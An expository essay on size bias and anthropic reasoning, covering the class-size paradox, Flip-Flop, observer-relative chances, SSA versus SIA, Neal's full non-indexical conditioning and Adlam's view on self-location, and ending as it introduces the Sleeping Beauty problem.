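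Suppose a college has nine classes of 10 students and one of 110. The average class has 20 students, but the average class size that students report is (90 × 10 + 110 × 110) ÷ 200, or 65, because 110 of the 200 places are in the big class. Feld and Grofman (1977), in *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, point out that for a given average class size, the size students experience depends on how much classes vary. If *n* is the size of a class, students experience an average of E[*n*] + Var(*n*)/E[*n*], which equals E[*n*] only if all the classes are the same size. For the same reason, your friends tend to have more friends than you do. People with many friends are more likely to be among yours, as *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (2020) notes.

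The groups can also be stretches of time. Suppose a dispatcher tosses a fair coin whenever a bus leaves, and sends the next one 5 minutes later on heads and 15 minutes later on tails. If you have just seen a bus leave, your credence that the toss for the next one landed heads should be 1/2. If you turn up at a random moment, it should be 1/4, because the short gaps fill only a quarter of the day. The average gap is 10 minutes, but your average wait is 6.25 minutes rather than 5, which is half the average gap. More irregular gaps make the wait longer still. Arratia and Goldstein show that if buses arrive entirely at random, the gap you land in is on average twice as long as the average gap, so your average wait equals the full average gap.

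A person who is picked doesn't always learn anything about how many others were picked. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, the host decides separately whether to greet each person in a huge crowd, with a small probability that gives two greetings on average. The number of greetings then very nearly follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) shows that size bias adds exactly 1 to a Poisson count, and that no other distribution has this property. The caterer expects two greetings. A guest who is greeted expects three, her own and two for other people, which is as many for other people as she expected before. The original game is different because a single toss determines how many people the host picks.

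### Two dark rooms

The size-biased formula doesn't apply to everyone who finds herself in a group. Stathis Papaioannou posted a counterexample to an internet mailing list in 2004. You stand in front of two closed doors, A and B. One leads to a room with 1,000 people and the other to a room with 10, but you don't know which is which. You toss a fair coin, go through door A on heads or door B on tails, and stand in the dark. The probability that you are in the crowded room is one half, because the coin toss alone decided which door you took.

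The probability that you are in the crowded room is 1/2, because your coin was as likely to send you to one room as to the other. The formula wrongly gives about 99%, because 1,000 of the 1,010 people who were there before you are in the crowded room.

Both figures are correct, but for different people. Someone drawn at random from the 1,010 should be 99% confident that she is in the crowded room. You should be only 50% confident, because nobody drew you at random from that group. If the experiment were repeated 1,000 times, you would be in the crowded room about 500 times, however many people it held.

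Finney (2004), in *RE: Observation selection effects*, replied that you are a typical member of the room only if you chose it in the same way as everyone else. He changed the story so that you get a biased coin, which lands on one side 99% of the time, though you don't know which side. If everyone else chose with a coin biased the same way as yours, about 1,000 of 1,010 people would go to one room and 10 to the other, which accounts for the crowd. Your coin also follows the bias 99% of the time, so you can be 99% confident that you are in the crowded room, even though you didn't know which door led to it.

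Your credence depends on whether the process that made one room crowded also decided where you went, not on whether your original coin was fair. Even a coin with a 99% bias would leave your credence at 1/2 if the direction of its bias had nothing to do with where the others went. If you have forgotten how you came in, and could be any of the 1,011 people now in the two rooms, your credence should return to about 99%, because only one of those people used the fair coin.

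Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, makes a similar comparison with numbered cells and balls. A prison has a small block with two cells and a large block with six. Each cell holds one prisoner, and the guards assigned the cells at random. A prisoner's credence that she is in the large block should be 6/8, or 3/4. Then she sees the number 2 on her door. Each block has exactly one cell with that number, so her credence falls to 1/2.

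Suppose one urn holds two numbered balls and another holds six. You choose an urn at random and draw ball number 2. Before you looked at the ball, the probability that you had chosen the large urn was 1/2. Drawing number 2 is three times as likely from the small urn, so the probability is now 1/4. The prisoner and the person with the ball have both seen a 2, and each group contains one 2, but their credences differ because the urns were equally likely to be chosen regardless of how many balls they held.

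Garisto describes the contrast as one between *being* in a group and *picking* from one. Balls behave the same way as prisoners if you pour both urns into a bag before you draw, so observers are not special here, though Garisto's wording can suggest that they are. The probability that the drawn ball came from the large urn is then 3/4, and it falls to 1/2 once you see the number 2. In Papaioannou's puzzle, the coin corresponds to choosing an urn first.

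### The slower lane

Drivers often feel that the next lane is moving faster. Redelmeier and Tibshirani suggest in *Are Those Other Drivers Really Going Faster?* that this can be an illusion that leads to needless lane changes, and that it can arise even when all the lanes have the same average speed. They attribute part of the error to drivers expecting to spend as much time passing other cars as being overtaken.

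Bostrom (2000), in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster*, replies that the drivers are usually right. Cars bunch up when they move slowly, so a slow lane tends to hold more of them. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour pass along each of two lanes, at 30 miles an hour in one and 60 in the other. Each mile of road then has 40 cars in the slow lane and 20 in the fast lane. If you choose a driver at random from that mile, the probability that the next lane is faster than hers is 2/3.

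As with the dark rooms, it matters how you choose her. A roadside interviewer who stops the same fraction of passing cars in each lane would get half of them from each, because 1,200 cars an hour pass in each lane. But an aerial photograph would show twice as many cars in the slow lane as in the fast lane.

A driver's feeling that the other lane is faster can be accurate at most moments and still mislead her about the whole journey. Suppose one lane moves at 30 miles an hour on odd-numbered miles and 60 on even-numbered miles, while the other lane does the reverse. Both lanes take three minutes to cover two miles, but a driver who stays in one lane spends two of those minutes beside a faster lane. Redelmeier and Tibshirani are right that she would be wrong to conclude that the other lane is faster overall, and Bostrom is right that it is faster most of the time. Whether she should change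 lanes depends on how long the difference will last. Bostrom thinks that changing is on average an advantage, because what matters to her is the speed over the next couple of miles, though she has to weigh this against the effort and the risk.

Finney doubted that people can think of themselves as typical drivers, because most choose a lane from long experience of the road, not at random, and they differ widely in age and personality. This is a good objection to drivers using 2/3 as their own credence when they know something relevant about their driving. A driver who habitually seeks out the faster lane, for example, should give a lower probability to the next lane being faster. But the figure for a randomly chosen driver is still 2/3.

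### Flip-Flop

Papaioannou then proposed a casino game. An odd number of players pay $1 each, and each flips a fair coin in private. The casino counts the results, and whichever side came up less often is the Winning Flip. Before the announcement, each player may keep her result or switch to the opposite one. Those who end up with the Winning Flip receive $2, and the others get nothing. Is there any advantage in switching?

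Papaioannou, quoted by Samish (2004) in *Re: Observation selection effects*, gives an argument for each answer. The Winning Flip is as likely to be heads as tails, so it seems that a player should break even whether or not she switches. Yet most players always start on the losing side. If all the players switched, the casino would pay out more than it took in, which is hard to explain unless switching was better for each of them.

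Switching is better. With three players there are eight equally likely sequences of flips. In the two where all three coins match, everyone has the losing side. In the other six, one of the three players has the winning side. A player who keeps her flip therefore wins in 6 of the 24 combinations of player and sequence, or 1/4, and a player who switches wins in 3/4. Heath (2004) gives the same figure for keeping in *Re: The FLip Flop Game*, and notes that a player's chance of winning with her own flip approaches 1/2 as more players join but never reaches it.

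With 101 players, the other 100 split evenly about 8% of the time, and your coin then puts you in the majority. In the other 92% of games, their flips alone determine which side is in the majority, and you have an even chance of being on it. The probability that you start in the majority is therefore 0.08 + 0.92 × 1/2, or 0.54. You gain about 8 cents a game on average if you switch, and lose the same amount if you keep your flip.

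The argument that you should break even is wrong because it uses the probability that heads wins (1/2) instead of the probability that heads wins *given that you flipped heads* (0.46). A bystander whose coin the casino doesn't count has no such information, so she can bet on either side and expect to break even.

In the dark rooms, a fair coin left your probability at 1/2 because the crowd sizes were already fixed when you tossed it. In this game, your coin helps determine the majority. Mikes (2004), in *Re: observation selection effects*, allowed that a player might think of himself as "the 'average guy'" and switch for that reason, but doubted that this could be quantified. It can be here, because the players' coins are independent and the casino counts them all.

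The players don't need to cooperate to benefit from switching, because the casino determines the Winning Flip from the original flips. If 100 players keep theirs, the only one who switches still wins with probability 0.54. In *Fwd: Re: Observation selection effects*, Mayes (2004) forwards a reply from Jesse Mazer, who instead imagined that the players were robots that all reasoned alike, so that each could assume that the rest would switch if it did. Mazer compared the game to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act as though one's choice could affect what others have done or will do.

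### Can insiders and outsiders rightly disagree?

In the greeting game, the guest and the caterer disagree about a coin, though both know the rules and neither has made a mistake. In *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* (1997), the philosopher John Leslie maintained that justified belief can also be "observer-relative in a rather paradoxical way", where the difference doesn't come down to one person knowing something that another doesn't. By "chances" he means what this report calls credences.

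In Leslie's example, 100 women are divided at random into a group of 95 and a group of 5. A fair coin toss then determines which is called the Heads group and which the Tails group. An outsider should be 50% confident that the Heads group is larger. But every woman should be 95% confident that her own group is larger, whether or not she knows its name. Since her group is either the Heads group or the Tails group, Leslie concluded that she and the outsider should hold very different views about the same groups, despite knowing the same facts about the set-up.

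The 95% figure is sound. If all 100 women say "my group is the larger one", 95 of them are right. The other five have equally good reasons for saying it and are wrong only by bad luck.

Bostrom, in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, argues that the mistake is in the next step. Suppose Liz is in the larger group, which happens to be the Heads group. "My group" and "the Heads group" then refer to the same 95 people, but Liz doesn't know that. She should give 95% to "my group is the larger" and 50% to "the Heads group is the larger", as the outsider does. Bostrom compares her to someone who hasn't learned that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star, and who can reasonably believe something about the planet under one name and doubt it under the other. If Liz gave 95% to the Heads group without knowing which group was hers, she would have just as much reason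 to give 95% to the Tails group, but only one of them can be the larger.

A bet shows the difference between the probability that the Heads group is larger and the probability that one's own group is larger. Bostrom imagines a Mr L who, as a participant in the experiment, gives a probability other than 50% to the Heads group being larger. If he says 95%, someone who thinks it is 50% can offer to trade at the midpoint, 72.5%. Mr L should be glad to pay $72.50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the Heads group is larger. The ticket wins half of the time, so he loses an average of $22.50 per ticket. A price of $95 would be fair if the ticket paid $100 when *his own* group was larger, because he would be in the larger group in 95 rounds out of 100.

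Once Liz learns that she is in the Heads group, her credence that it is the larger group rises to 95%. But she now knows something the outsider doesn't. If he also learns that Liz is in the Heads group, what he should believe depends on how she came to his attention.

| How the outsider chose Liz, whom he finds in the Heads group | His credence that the Heads group is the larger |
|---|---|
| At random from all 100 women | 95% |
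| At random from the larger group | 100% |
| At random from the Heads group | 50% |

Bostrom discusses the first two cases and argues that Liz would agree with the outsider in each if she knew how he had chosen her. The same is true in the third case. When Liz knows only that she belongs to the Heads group, her odds that it is the larger group are 19 to 1. But the outsider had a 1/95 chance of drawing her if the group has 95 members and a 1/5 chance if it has five. The likelihood ratio is 1/19, which reduces her odds to 1 to 1, so she and the outsider both assign a probability of 50%.

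Two insiders can also resolve their differences in this way. Liz, in the Heads group, is 95% confident that her group is the larger, and Mary, in the Tails group, is 95% confident that hers is. Suppose the organiser draws two of the 100 women at random and connects them by telephone, and they turn out to be Liz and Mary. The probability that the woman drawn with Liz is in the Tails group is 5/99 if the Heads group is the larger and 95/99 if it is the smaller. This likelihood ratio of 1/19 exactly cancels Liz's odds of 19 to 1. The same reasoning applies to Mary with the groups swapped, so both should now give each group a probability of 1/2 of being the larger.

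So insiders and outsiders can rightly disagree, but in these cases only while their evidence differs. The disagreement looks paradoxical because it is easy to pass on a fact without saying how one learned it. Bostrom observes that another person's observation has to reach you before it can be evidence for you, and that this step may involve a selection effect of its own. If you hear that Mr Ping sees a red room, you need to consider why you didn't hear instead about Mr Pong, who sees a green one.

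In the greeting game, the extra step can remove the guest's evidence altogether. Suppose the caterer asks the host to send him one of the guests he has greeted, and the host, choosing at random if there are two, sends you. The caterer's credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because a greeted guest would have arrived however the coin landed. Your credence in heads was 1/3 before you were sent. But the host had to send you if the coin landed heads, whereas on tails he might have sent the other guest. Being sent therefore doubles your odds on heads from 1:2 to 1:1, which raises your credence to 1/2, the same as the caterer's. If the caterer had instead walked up to a booth at random and asked the guest inside whether the host had greeted her, a yes would have lowered his credence to 1/3, the same as hers.

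Bostrom thinks that your own observations need no such account, because nobody had to pass them on to you. That raises no problem for the guests, who are in their booths whichever way the coin lands, but it may raise one in his bookie example, where the toss determines how many people will exist.

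## Is your own existence evidence about the toss that led to it?

In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in Room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms are dark, and everyone in them knows the rules. You find yourself in one of the rooms. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Then the lights come on and you see the number 1 on the wall. How confident should you be now?

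Bostrom calls the case Incubator in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it God's Coin Toss in the university lecture *Fun With the Anthropic Principle*. In their versions, heads creates two people, who differ in beard or hair colour, but the arithmetic is the same.

The machine case resembles the greeting game, where a greeted guest should give heads a credence of 1/3. But in the greeting game, the guests are already in their booths when the host tosses his coin. Any of them might not be greeted, so there is a definite probability that the host will greet you, and it is twice as high on tails as on heads. The machine doesn't choose from people who already exist, so nobody can find out that it didn't create her. It is therefore unclear what "the probability that the machine creates you" could mean, or whether it is higher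 on tails than on heads.

### Two rules for one coin

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, the set of observers you count yourself among. Suppose the class is everyone the machine creates. Somebody exists however the coin lands, so your existence is no evidence about the toss, and your credence in heads is 1/2 before you see your room number. You are certain to be in Room 1 on heads but equally likely to be in either room on tails, so seeing the number 1 is twice as probable on heads. Seeing it raises your odds on heads to 2 to 1 and your credence to 2/3.

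The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds an earlier step. Given that you exist, you weight each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers who would exist if it were true. Tails creates two observers and heads creates one, so your odds on heads start at 1 to 2, a credence of 1/3. Seeing the number 1 doubles those odds to 1 to 1, a credence of 1/2.

| Rule | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 | Credence in heads in the dark | Credence in heads after seeing "1" |
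|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If there were 1,000 worlds, each with its own machine, about 500 people would live in heads worlds and 1,000 in tails worlds. SIA amounts to picking one of these 1,500 people at random, and SSA to picking a world at random and then one of its inhabitants. This comparison doesn't settle which rule is right, because the original case has only one world and one toss.

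Bostrom argues that it is incoherent to give heads a credence of 1/2 both before and after you see that you are in Room 1, even though the coin is fair and Room 1 is occupied either way. Before the lights come on, you know that seeing the number 2 would rule out heads. Your present credence has to be an average of the credences you might end up with, so if seeing 2 would lower it to 0, seeing 1 must raise it. If you start at 1/2, you must therefore finish above it, and you can finish at 1/2 only by starting lower. Bostrom takes the SSA answers as his working assumption, though he later replaces them with a more complicated model.

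Aaronson suggests a picture that could justify the extra step in SIA, in which the bodies in each world get their souls from a warehouse. A world with two bodies takes two souls, so yours is twice as likely to be among them as in a world with one body. The machine would then act like the host of the greeting game, but few people believe in the warehouse. Critics also object that SIA makes people far too confident in theories with enormous populations, an objection known as the Presumptuous Philosopher. A defender can reply that SIA doesn't depend on souls, only on the idea that a world with more people offers more opportunities for someone exactly like you to exist. Whether that idea is sound depends on what "someone exactly like you" means, which can be made precise without either rule.

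### Whom do you count?

SSA also has a difficulty, which is easiest to see by starting with a case it handles well. In Bostrom's Dungeon, the world consists of 100 cells, 90 blue on the outside and 10 red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows this and nothing else relevant should be 90% confident that her cell is blue. SIA gives the same answer because the number of prisoners isn't in doubt.

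Suppose there are also 100 guards, who know that they are guards. If a prisoner includes them in her reference class, 90 of the 200 observers are in blue cells and 10 are in red ones. But she knows that she isn't a guard, so the odds that she is in a blue cell are still 9 to 1.

With the machine's coin, it does. Suppose that *k* bystanders exist however the coin lands, and that everyone knows who is a bystander and who isn't. On heads, one observer in 1 + *k* comes from the machine. On tails, two in 2 + *k* do. If your class includes the bystanders, finding that you come from the machine is evidence about the coin, and SSA gives

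**odds on heads = 1/(1 + *k*) ÷ 2/(2 + *k*) = (2 + *k*) / (2 + 2*k*)**

Seeing the number 1 then doubles these odds, as before.

| Bystanders in the class | Credence in heads in the dark | Credence in heads after seeing "1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 35.3% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 | 33.4% | 50.0% |

Under SSA, your credence depends on whether you include the bystanders in your reference class, even though they have nothing to do with the toss. Your credences stay at 1/2 and 2/3 if you leave them out, however many there are, but including enough of them gives practically the same answers as SIA.

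An example from Leslie suggests that the class should be fairly wide. A plan calls for raising three people of one sex and, centuries later, 5,000 of the other. You know that you are female, and you learn that you are one of these people. Leslie says you should be almost certain that the large batch is female, since 5,000 people would be right to reason this way about their own sex and only three would be wrong. It would be a mistake to object that you were bound to find yourself female whichever batch was large. Bostrom concludes that men and women can belong to the same class, and that similar examples would extend it to people who differ in height, wealth or fame. But these examples don't show where the class should end.

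In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal treats this as a reason to give up SSA. He says that the choice of a class expresses an ethical judgement, if it expresses anything, and that such a judgement shouldn't affect beliefs about facts. Bostrom answers that reasonable people can differ over the class just as they can over a prior, the credences one starts from before looking at the evidence. Neal replies that a prior at least expresses beliefs about the world.

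SIA avoids the problem because the size of the class cancels. With *k* bystanders, SIA multiplies the odds on heads by (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*), which cancels the same two numbers in the formula above. This leaves the number of people in your situation on heads divided by the number on tails. That ratio is 1/2 in the dark and 1/1 once you know you are in Room 1. Neal proves that this holds for any class wide enough to include everyone who could have observed what you have.

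### The bookie's odds

The rules can also lead people in the same world to disagree. In one of Bostrom's examples, a fair coin toss creates a group of ten people if it lands heads and a group of one if it lands tails. Another person, the bookie, exists either way. Everyone knows the set-up and knows whether she is the bookie.

If SSA's reference class includes everyone, the probability of being the bookie is 1/11 on heads and 1/2 on tails. The bookie's odds on heads are therefore 1/11 ÷ 1/2, or 2 to 11, a credence of 2/13. For a member of the group, the probabilities are 10/11 and 1/2, so the odds are 20 to 11 and the credence is 20/31.

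SIA first multiplies the odds on heads by 11/2, because there are 11 people if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The bookie's odds become 11/2 × 2/11 = 1, and a group member's become 11/2 × 20/11 = 10.

| Person | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Bookie | 2/13 (15%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Member of the group | 20/31 (65%) | 10/11 (91%) |

SSA gives the bookie a credence of 2/13 in heads, making her 85% confident of tails. This looks odd, because she was certain to exist and to be the bookie, and she knows that the coin was fair. She could stay at 1/2 by counting only bookies in her reference class. If the group also counted only its own members, they would stay at 1/2 too, and everyone would agree. With SIA, the bookie stays at 1/2 whatever her reference class, but the group's credence in heads moves much further from 1/2.

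Bostrom again traces the disagreement to a difference in evidence, here between "I am the bookie" and "I am in the group". He also finds that people who follow SSA couldn't bet against one another with each expecting to gain. Suppose that each member of the group stakes *a* dollars on heads, to win *b* dollars from the bookie. A member expects to gain if 20*b* is more than 11*a*. The bookie has to pay ten members on heads but collects from only one on tails, so she expects to gain if 11*a* is more than 20*b*, and no bet can meet both conditions.

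Under SIA, 10*b* would have to be both more than *a* and less than *a*, so again there is no such bet. Betting with just one member, drawn at random, doesn't help the bookie either. A member is one tenth as likely to be drawn on heads as on tails, which reduces the drawn member's odds to the bookie's own, 2 to 11 under SSA and 1 to 1 under SIA. Both rules therefore pass the test, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

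### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal proposes to do without both rules. His method, full non-indexical conditioning, uses everything a person knows except who, where or when she is. It has four steps:

1. List everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher and your opinion of rice pudding.
2. Restate it without the word "I", as "someone with exactly these memories exists".
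3. Work out how probable that statement is on each hypothesis.
4. Apply Bayes' rule.

Suppose that any person the machine creates has a tiny probability ε of having exactly your memories. On heads it creates one person, so the probability that someone has your memories is ε. On tails it creates two, so the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)², or 2ε − ε², which is almost exactly 2ε. The odds on heads are therefore 1 to 2, and your credence in heads is 1/3. When the lights come on and you see that you are in Room 1, your evidence becomes that someone with exactly these memories is in Room 1. This has probability ε on either result, so your credence in heads rises to 1/2. SIA gives the same answers, but this method requires no reference class and no separate assumption about existence.

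Neal uses an ordinary case to show that the answer depends on how detailed the evidence you condition on is. Researchers have recruited you for an experiment, along with an unknown number of others. The total was initially equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. Everyone goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. The researchers were 20 times as likely to recruit you if they wanted 20 people as if they wanted one, so the probability that you are the sole recruit is 1/210, or 0.5%, and the probability that there are 20 recruits is 20/210, or 9.5%. If you condition only on the fact that somebody got this sequence, you get the wrong figures, 0.9% and 6.9%. Conditioning on a full description of you gives the right ones, because hardly anyone else could fit it, and so learning that someone who fits it took part is as informative as learning that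 you did.

The method runs into trouble if exact duplicates are likely. Suppose everyone the machine creates is sure to have the same memories, so ε is 1. Somebody with your memories then exists whether the coin lands heads or tails, so your credence in the dark is 1/2. If you see the number 1, it stays at 1/2, because somebody with your memories sees that number either way. If you see 2, it falls to 0. You would know in advance that looking at the wall might lower your credence but could never raise it, which violates the requirement about averages that Bostrom used against the answer of 1/2 both times.

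Neal replies that real duplicates would never match exactly. A fly on the wall might crawl up in one room and down in the other, and details like that are enough to tell two people's experiences apart. He also distrusts conclusions from thought experiments that depend on fantastic assumptions, and applies his method only to universes too small to be likely to contain two people with exactly the same memories. This seems a fair answer for the machine's coin, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks the universe may be infinite.

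Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, change the method by restoring the fact that the observer is you. They call their version full indexical conditioning. Neal had mentioned an idea of that name and rejected it, because it seemed to require each person to have a mysterious "essence" that no duplicate could share. For a reasoner called Alice, the evidence in the new version has two parts, whose probabilities multiply:

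**probability that Alice exists × probability that Alice is the one selected, given that she exists**

The first factor is Neal's, and the second is 1 divided by the number of observers in the reference class. Brewer and colleagues imagine a professor who writes a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories, and who can't predict which of the existing observers the user will be. They don't suppose that anyone actually draws Alice's name.

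If the class contains only the machine's creations, Alice's chance of existing times her chance of being selected is ε × 1 on heads and 2ε × 1/2 on tails. These are equal because the smaller chance of selection on tails offsets her second chance to exist, so the credence in heads is 1/2. If her description includes being in Room 1, the product is ε × 1 on heads and ε × 1/2 on tails, so the credence in heads is 2/3. Both answers match those of SSA. Brewer and colleagues want this cancellation because, without it, Alice could conclude from her existence alone that life is common in the universe.

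The selection factor again requires a choice of reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If her class is the people of Wales and the United States, her birth is evidence for a larger Welsh share of that total, and her credence that Wales has the larger population could rise from 1/2 to 3/4. If the class is everyone in Britain and North America, her birth is evidence for a larger Welsh share of the new total. This share is Britain's share of the total times Wales's share of Britain's population. The two calculations concern different proportions, so they don't conflict. Alice is wrong about Wales, but Brewer and colleagues point out that any statistical method misleads some people who get untypical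 data.

This defence works when the question is about proportions, but in the machine's case the question is about the coin. Adding *k* bystanders to the class makes the selection factor 1/(1 + *k*) on heads and 1/(2 + *k*) on tails, so the probability of heads falls from 1/2 towards 1/3 as *k* grows, as in the table of bystanders. If the class contains only Alice, the selection factor is 1 and the answer is also 1/3. Brewer and colleagues recognise that this class turns their method into Neal's, and rule it out as too small. But their preference for large classes gives nearly the same answer when there are many bystanders. In an otherwise empty world the largest available class gives 1/2, but if someone built the machine on Earth, with billions of bystanders, it would give almost exactly 1/3.

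### Is existing like being picked?

Another view denies that existence is a random sample. Suppose a visitor chooses one of the two rooms at random and opens the door. The room is occupied with probability 1/2 on heads and with certainty on tails, so if she finds somebody there, her credence in heads should fall to 1/3. On this view, the occupant's credence should stay at 1/2, because she could not have found herself missing, whereas the visitor might have found an empty room. The visit also gives the occupant no evidence about the toss, since the visitor was as likely to choose the occupant's room on heads as on tails.

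If the visitor and the occupant then see that they are in Room 1, the visitor returns to 1/2, because that room has an occupant however the coin lands. The occupant moves to 2/3. They can rationally disagree at both stages, much as the guest and the caterer do in the greeting game.

The answer therefore depends on how people come to exist. Suppose two embryos are frozen before the toss, and staff thaw one at random on heads and both on tails. A person who grew from one of them should give heads a probability of 1/3, because her embryo already existed and might have stayed frozen. Now suppose a woman goes to sleep and the machine divides her into two people only on tails. Someone would wake with her memories either way, so waking is no reason to move from 1/2. On the view that existing doesn't in itself make someone a random sample, the embryo reasoning applies to people the machine creates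 only if there is evidence that they were drawn in a similar way.

But someone who rejects every kind of draw will find it hard to defend the occupant's figures. Over 1,000 runs, the visitor meets an occupant about 250 times after heads and 500 times after tails. Each meeting involves one visitor and one occupant, and only a third of the meetings follow heads. To get 1/2 for the occupant, we have to choose a single inhabitant of each world as "you" and ignore meetings with anyone else. Choosing that inhabitant at random leaves 250 meetings after heads and 250 after tails. This is the random pick that SSA uses, made among actual people instead of possible ones. The occupant also needs it to reach 2/3 in Room 1.

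In Neal's example, a sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. He regularly stays with two women in different ports, and both want a child by him. If the coin lands tails, he has a child with each. If it lands heads, he has only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and neither you nor your mother knows about the other woman's situation or the order of the cities. Neal asks how probable it is that you are his only child.

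Your mother would have had a child with probability 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so she should give heads a probability of 1/3. Neal argues that you should agree with her, since you both have the same information. If you later find that your city comes first in the guidebook, your birth was certain either way, and the probability of heads becomes 1/2.

Someone who favours 1/2 for the machine can reply that your mother existed before the toss, so "her child" was a candidate for existence in a way that the machine's creations were not. But if the rooms also existed before the toss, the occupant can reason similarly about *this room*, which might have been Room 2 and might have stayed empty. The remaining objection is that she is thinking about this room only because she is in it, whereas the visitor chose it without knowing whether anyone was there. This has some force, but it doesn't apply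 to the sailor's child, whose mother would have been just as interested in the toss if she had remained childless.

Garisto reaches a related answer by distinguishing being in a group from picking from one. He calls a selection *inclusive* if every possibility is real and *exclusive* if only one is. The machine's coin toss is exclusive because the coin lands on only one side, so Garisto first picks a world and then a person in it, which gives 1/2 and then 2/3. If both outcomes were real, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, one of the three people would be in a heads world, and the answers would be 1/3 and then 1/2. Garisto calls SIA a "kludge factor" because it applies the same weighting by population in both situations.

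One drawback of this approach is that your credence about the coin depends on things you may never be able to observe. Suppose that a second machine runs the same experiment in a distant galaxy, and you don't know which machine made you. Both coins landed heads with probability 1/4, in which case yours did. They landed differently with probability 1/2, in which case one of the three people came from a heads toss. Under SSA your credence in heads is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12, and with many more machines it would approach 1/3.

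Garisto accepts such dependence because he wants people to state their assumptions. But the reality of only one outcome can't by itself justify 1/2. The host's coin in the greeting game also lands on only one side, and a greeted guest should still answer 1/3. The exclusive calculation gives 1/2 for the machine's coin only if you assume that you were no more likely to exist on tails than on heads, which is the point in dispute.

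### Are such credences fixed at all?

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) doubts that reason requires any particular answer to some of these questions. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's location. If you wake without a clock, you may wonder whether it is seven or eight. Adlam calls this *superficial* self-locating uncertainty, because each answer corresponds to a different way the world might be, and a physical process, your sleep, determines which is true. The uncertainty is *pure* if you know everything about the world and still don't know which of several observers with identical experiences you are. No process assigned you to one of these observers, so there are no chances for your credences to match.

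Adlam argues that betting can't supply the missing constraint. Bostrom defends the answer of 90% in the Dungeon by pointing out that if all the prisoners share some other credence, a bookmaker can offer them bets on which they are certain to lose money as a group. Adlam replies that this matters only to a prisoner who cares about the group's total winnings. She imagines that someone makes five copies of you and randomly gives them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each copy then spends a year in a coma, receiving food in proportion to her number. When she wakes, she bets on what her number is before she can tell how heavy she is. If the copies want to maximise their total winnings, they should all bet on 1, which is right for two of them. But if they value each copy's winnings in proportion to her body mass, they should all bet on 10. Their bets reflect what they care about, and Adlam sees nothing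 irrational in either preference.

She also doesn't think we must treat the possibilities as equally likely just because we have no reason to favour any of them. A die can land on 1 or not on 1, but that doesn't make the probability of a 1 equal to 1/2. We divide the outcomes into six because of the die's symmetry and the way people throw it. When uncertainty is purely self-locating, there is no throw on which to base such a division.

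Adlam focuses on uncertainty within a single world, but she thinks her conclusion carries over when several worlds are possible. You may then divide each world's credence among its observers in any consistent way. In the case of the machine's coin, suppose you give tails a credence of 1/2 and assign a fraction *s* of that to being in Room 1. If you then see the number 1 and update in the usual way, your credence in heads becomes 1/(1 + *s*). An even split gives 2/3, which is SSA's answer, but if nothing requires an even split, any answer from 1/2 to 1 would be allowed.

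The philosopher David Builes objects that an uneven split leads to strange disagreements. If you lean towards thinking you are in Room 1, an exact duplicate in Room 2 will also lean towards thinking she is in Room 1. Adlam answers that such disagreement is a fault only if there is one right credence, and she denies that there is.

Varying the numbers in the Dungeon makes a harder case for Adlam. If 91 cells are blue, then 92, and so on up to 100, the prisoners end up certain that their cells are blue. Bostrom finds it plausible that their credence should approach 1 along the way. Discussing a similar series, Adlam replies that certainty at the end can rest on an impersonal fact. In the Dungeon, this would be the fact that nobody with a prisoner's experiences is in a red cell. That is false as long as one cell is red, so the prisoners' credence doesn't have to rise gradually. Her reply is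 consistent, but it seems to answer a different question from the prisoner's, which is what colour the prisoner's own cell is. Adlam has to allow that a prisoner who is 99% confident of red when 99 of the 100 cells are blue may be perfectly rational.

Adlam's argument also applies to fewer cases than it might seem to, because it requires observers whose experiences match exactly. She notes that if one of two copies wakes with sore eyes, we can ask where the copy with sore eyes is, and a physical process determines the answer. The people in the machine's rooms would differ in some such detail, if only in what a fly on the wall was doing. The occupant of Room 1 could therefore still ask how probable it was, given heads and given tails, that someone with exactly her experiences would exist, and Neal's method answers that question.

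## What should Sleeping Beauty believe about the coin?

The machine's coin was puzzling partly because nobody could discover that the machine had not created her. The Sleeping Beauty problem avoids this difficulty because it concerns one person who exists however the coin lands. Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) made the problem well known. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of similar examples in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff, had already given it its name.

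On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty their plan and put her to sleep. They then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same, and nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer 1/2, and thirders answer 1/3.

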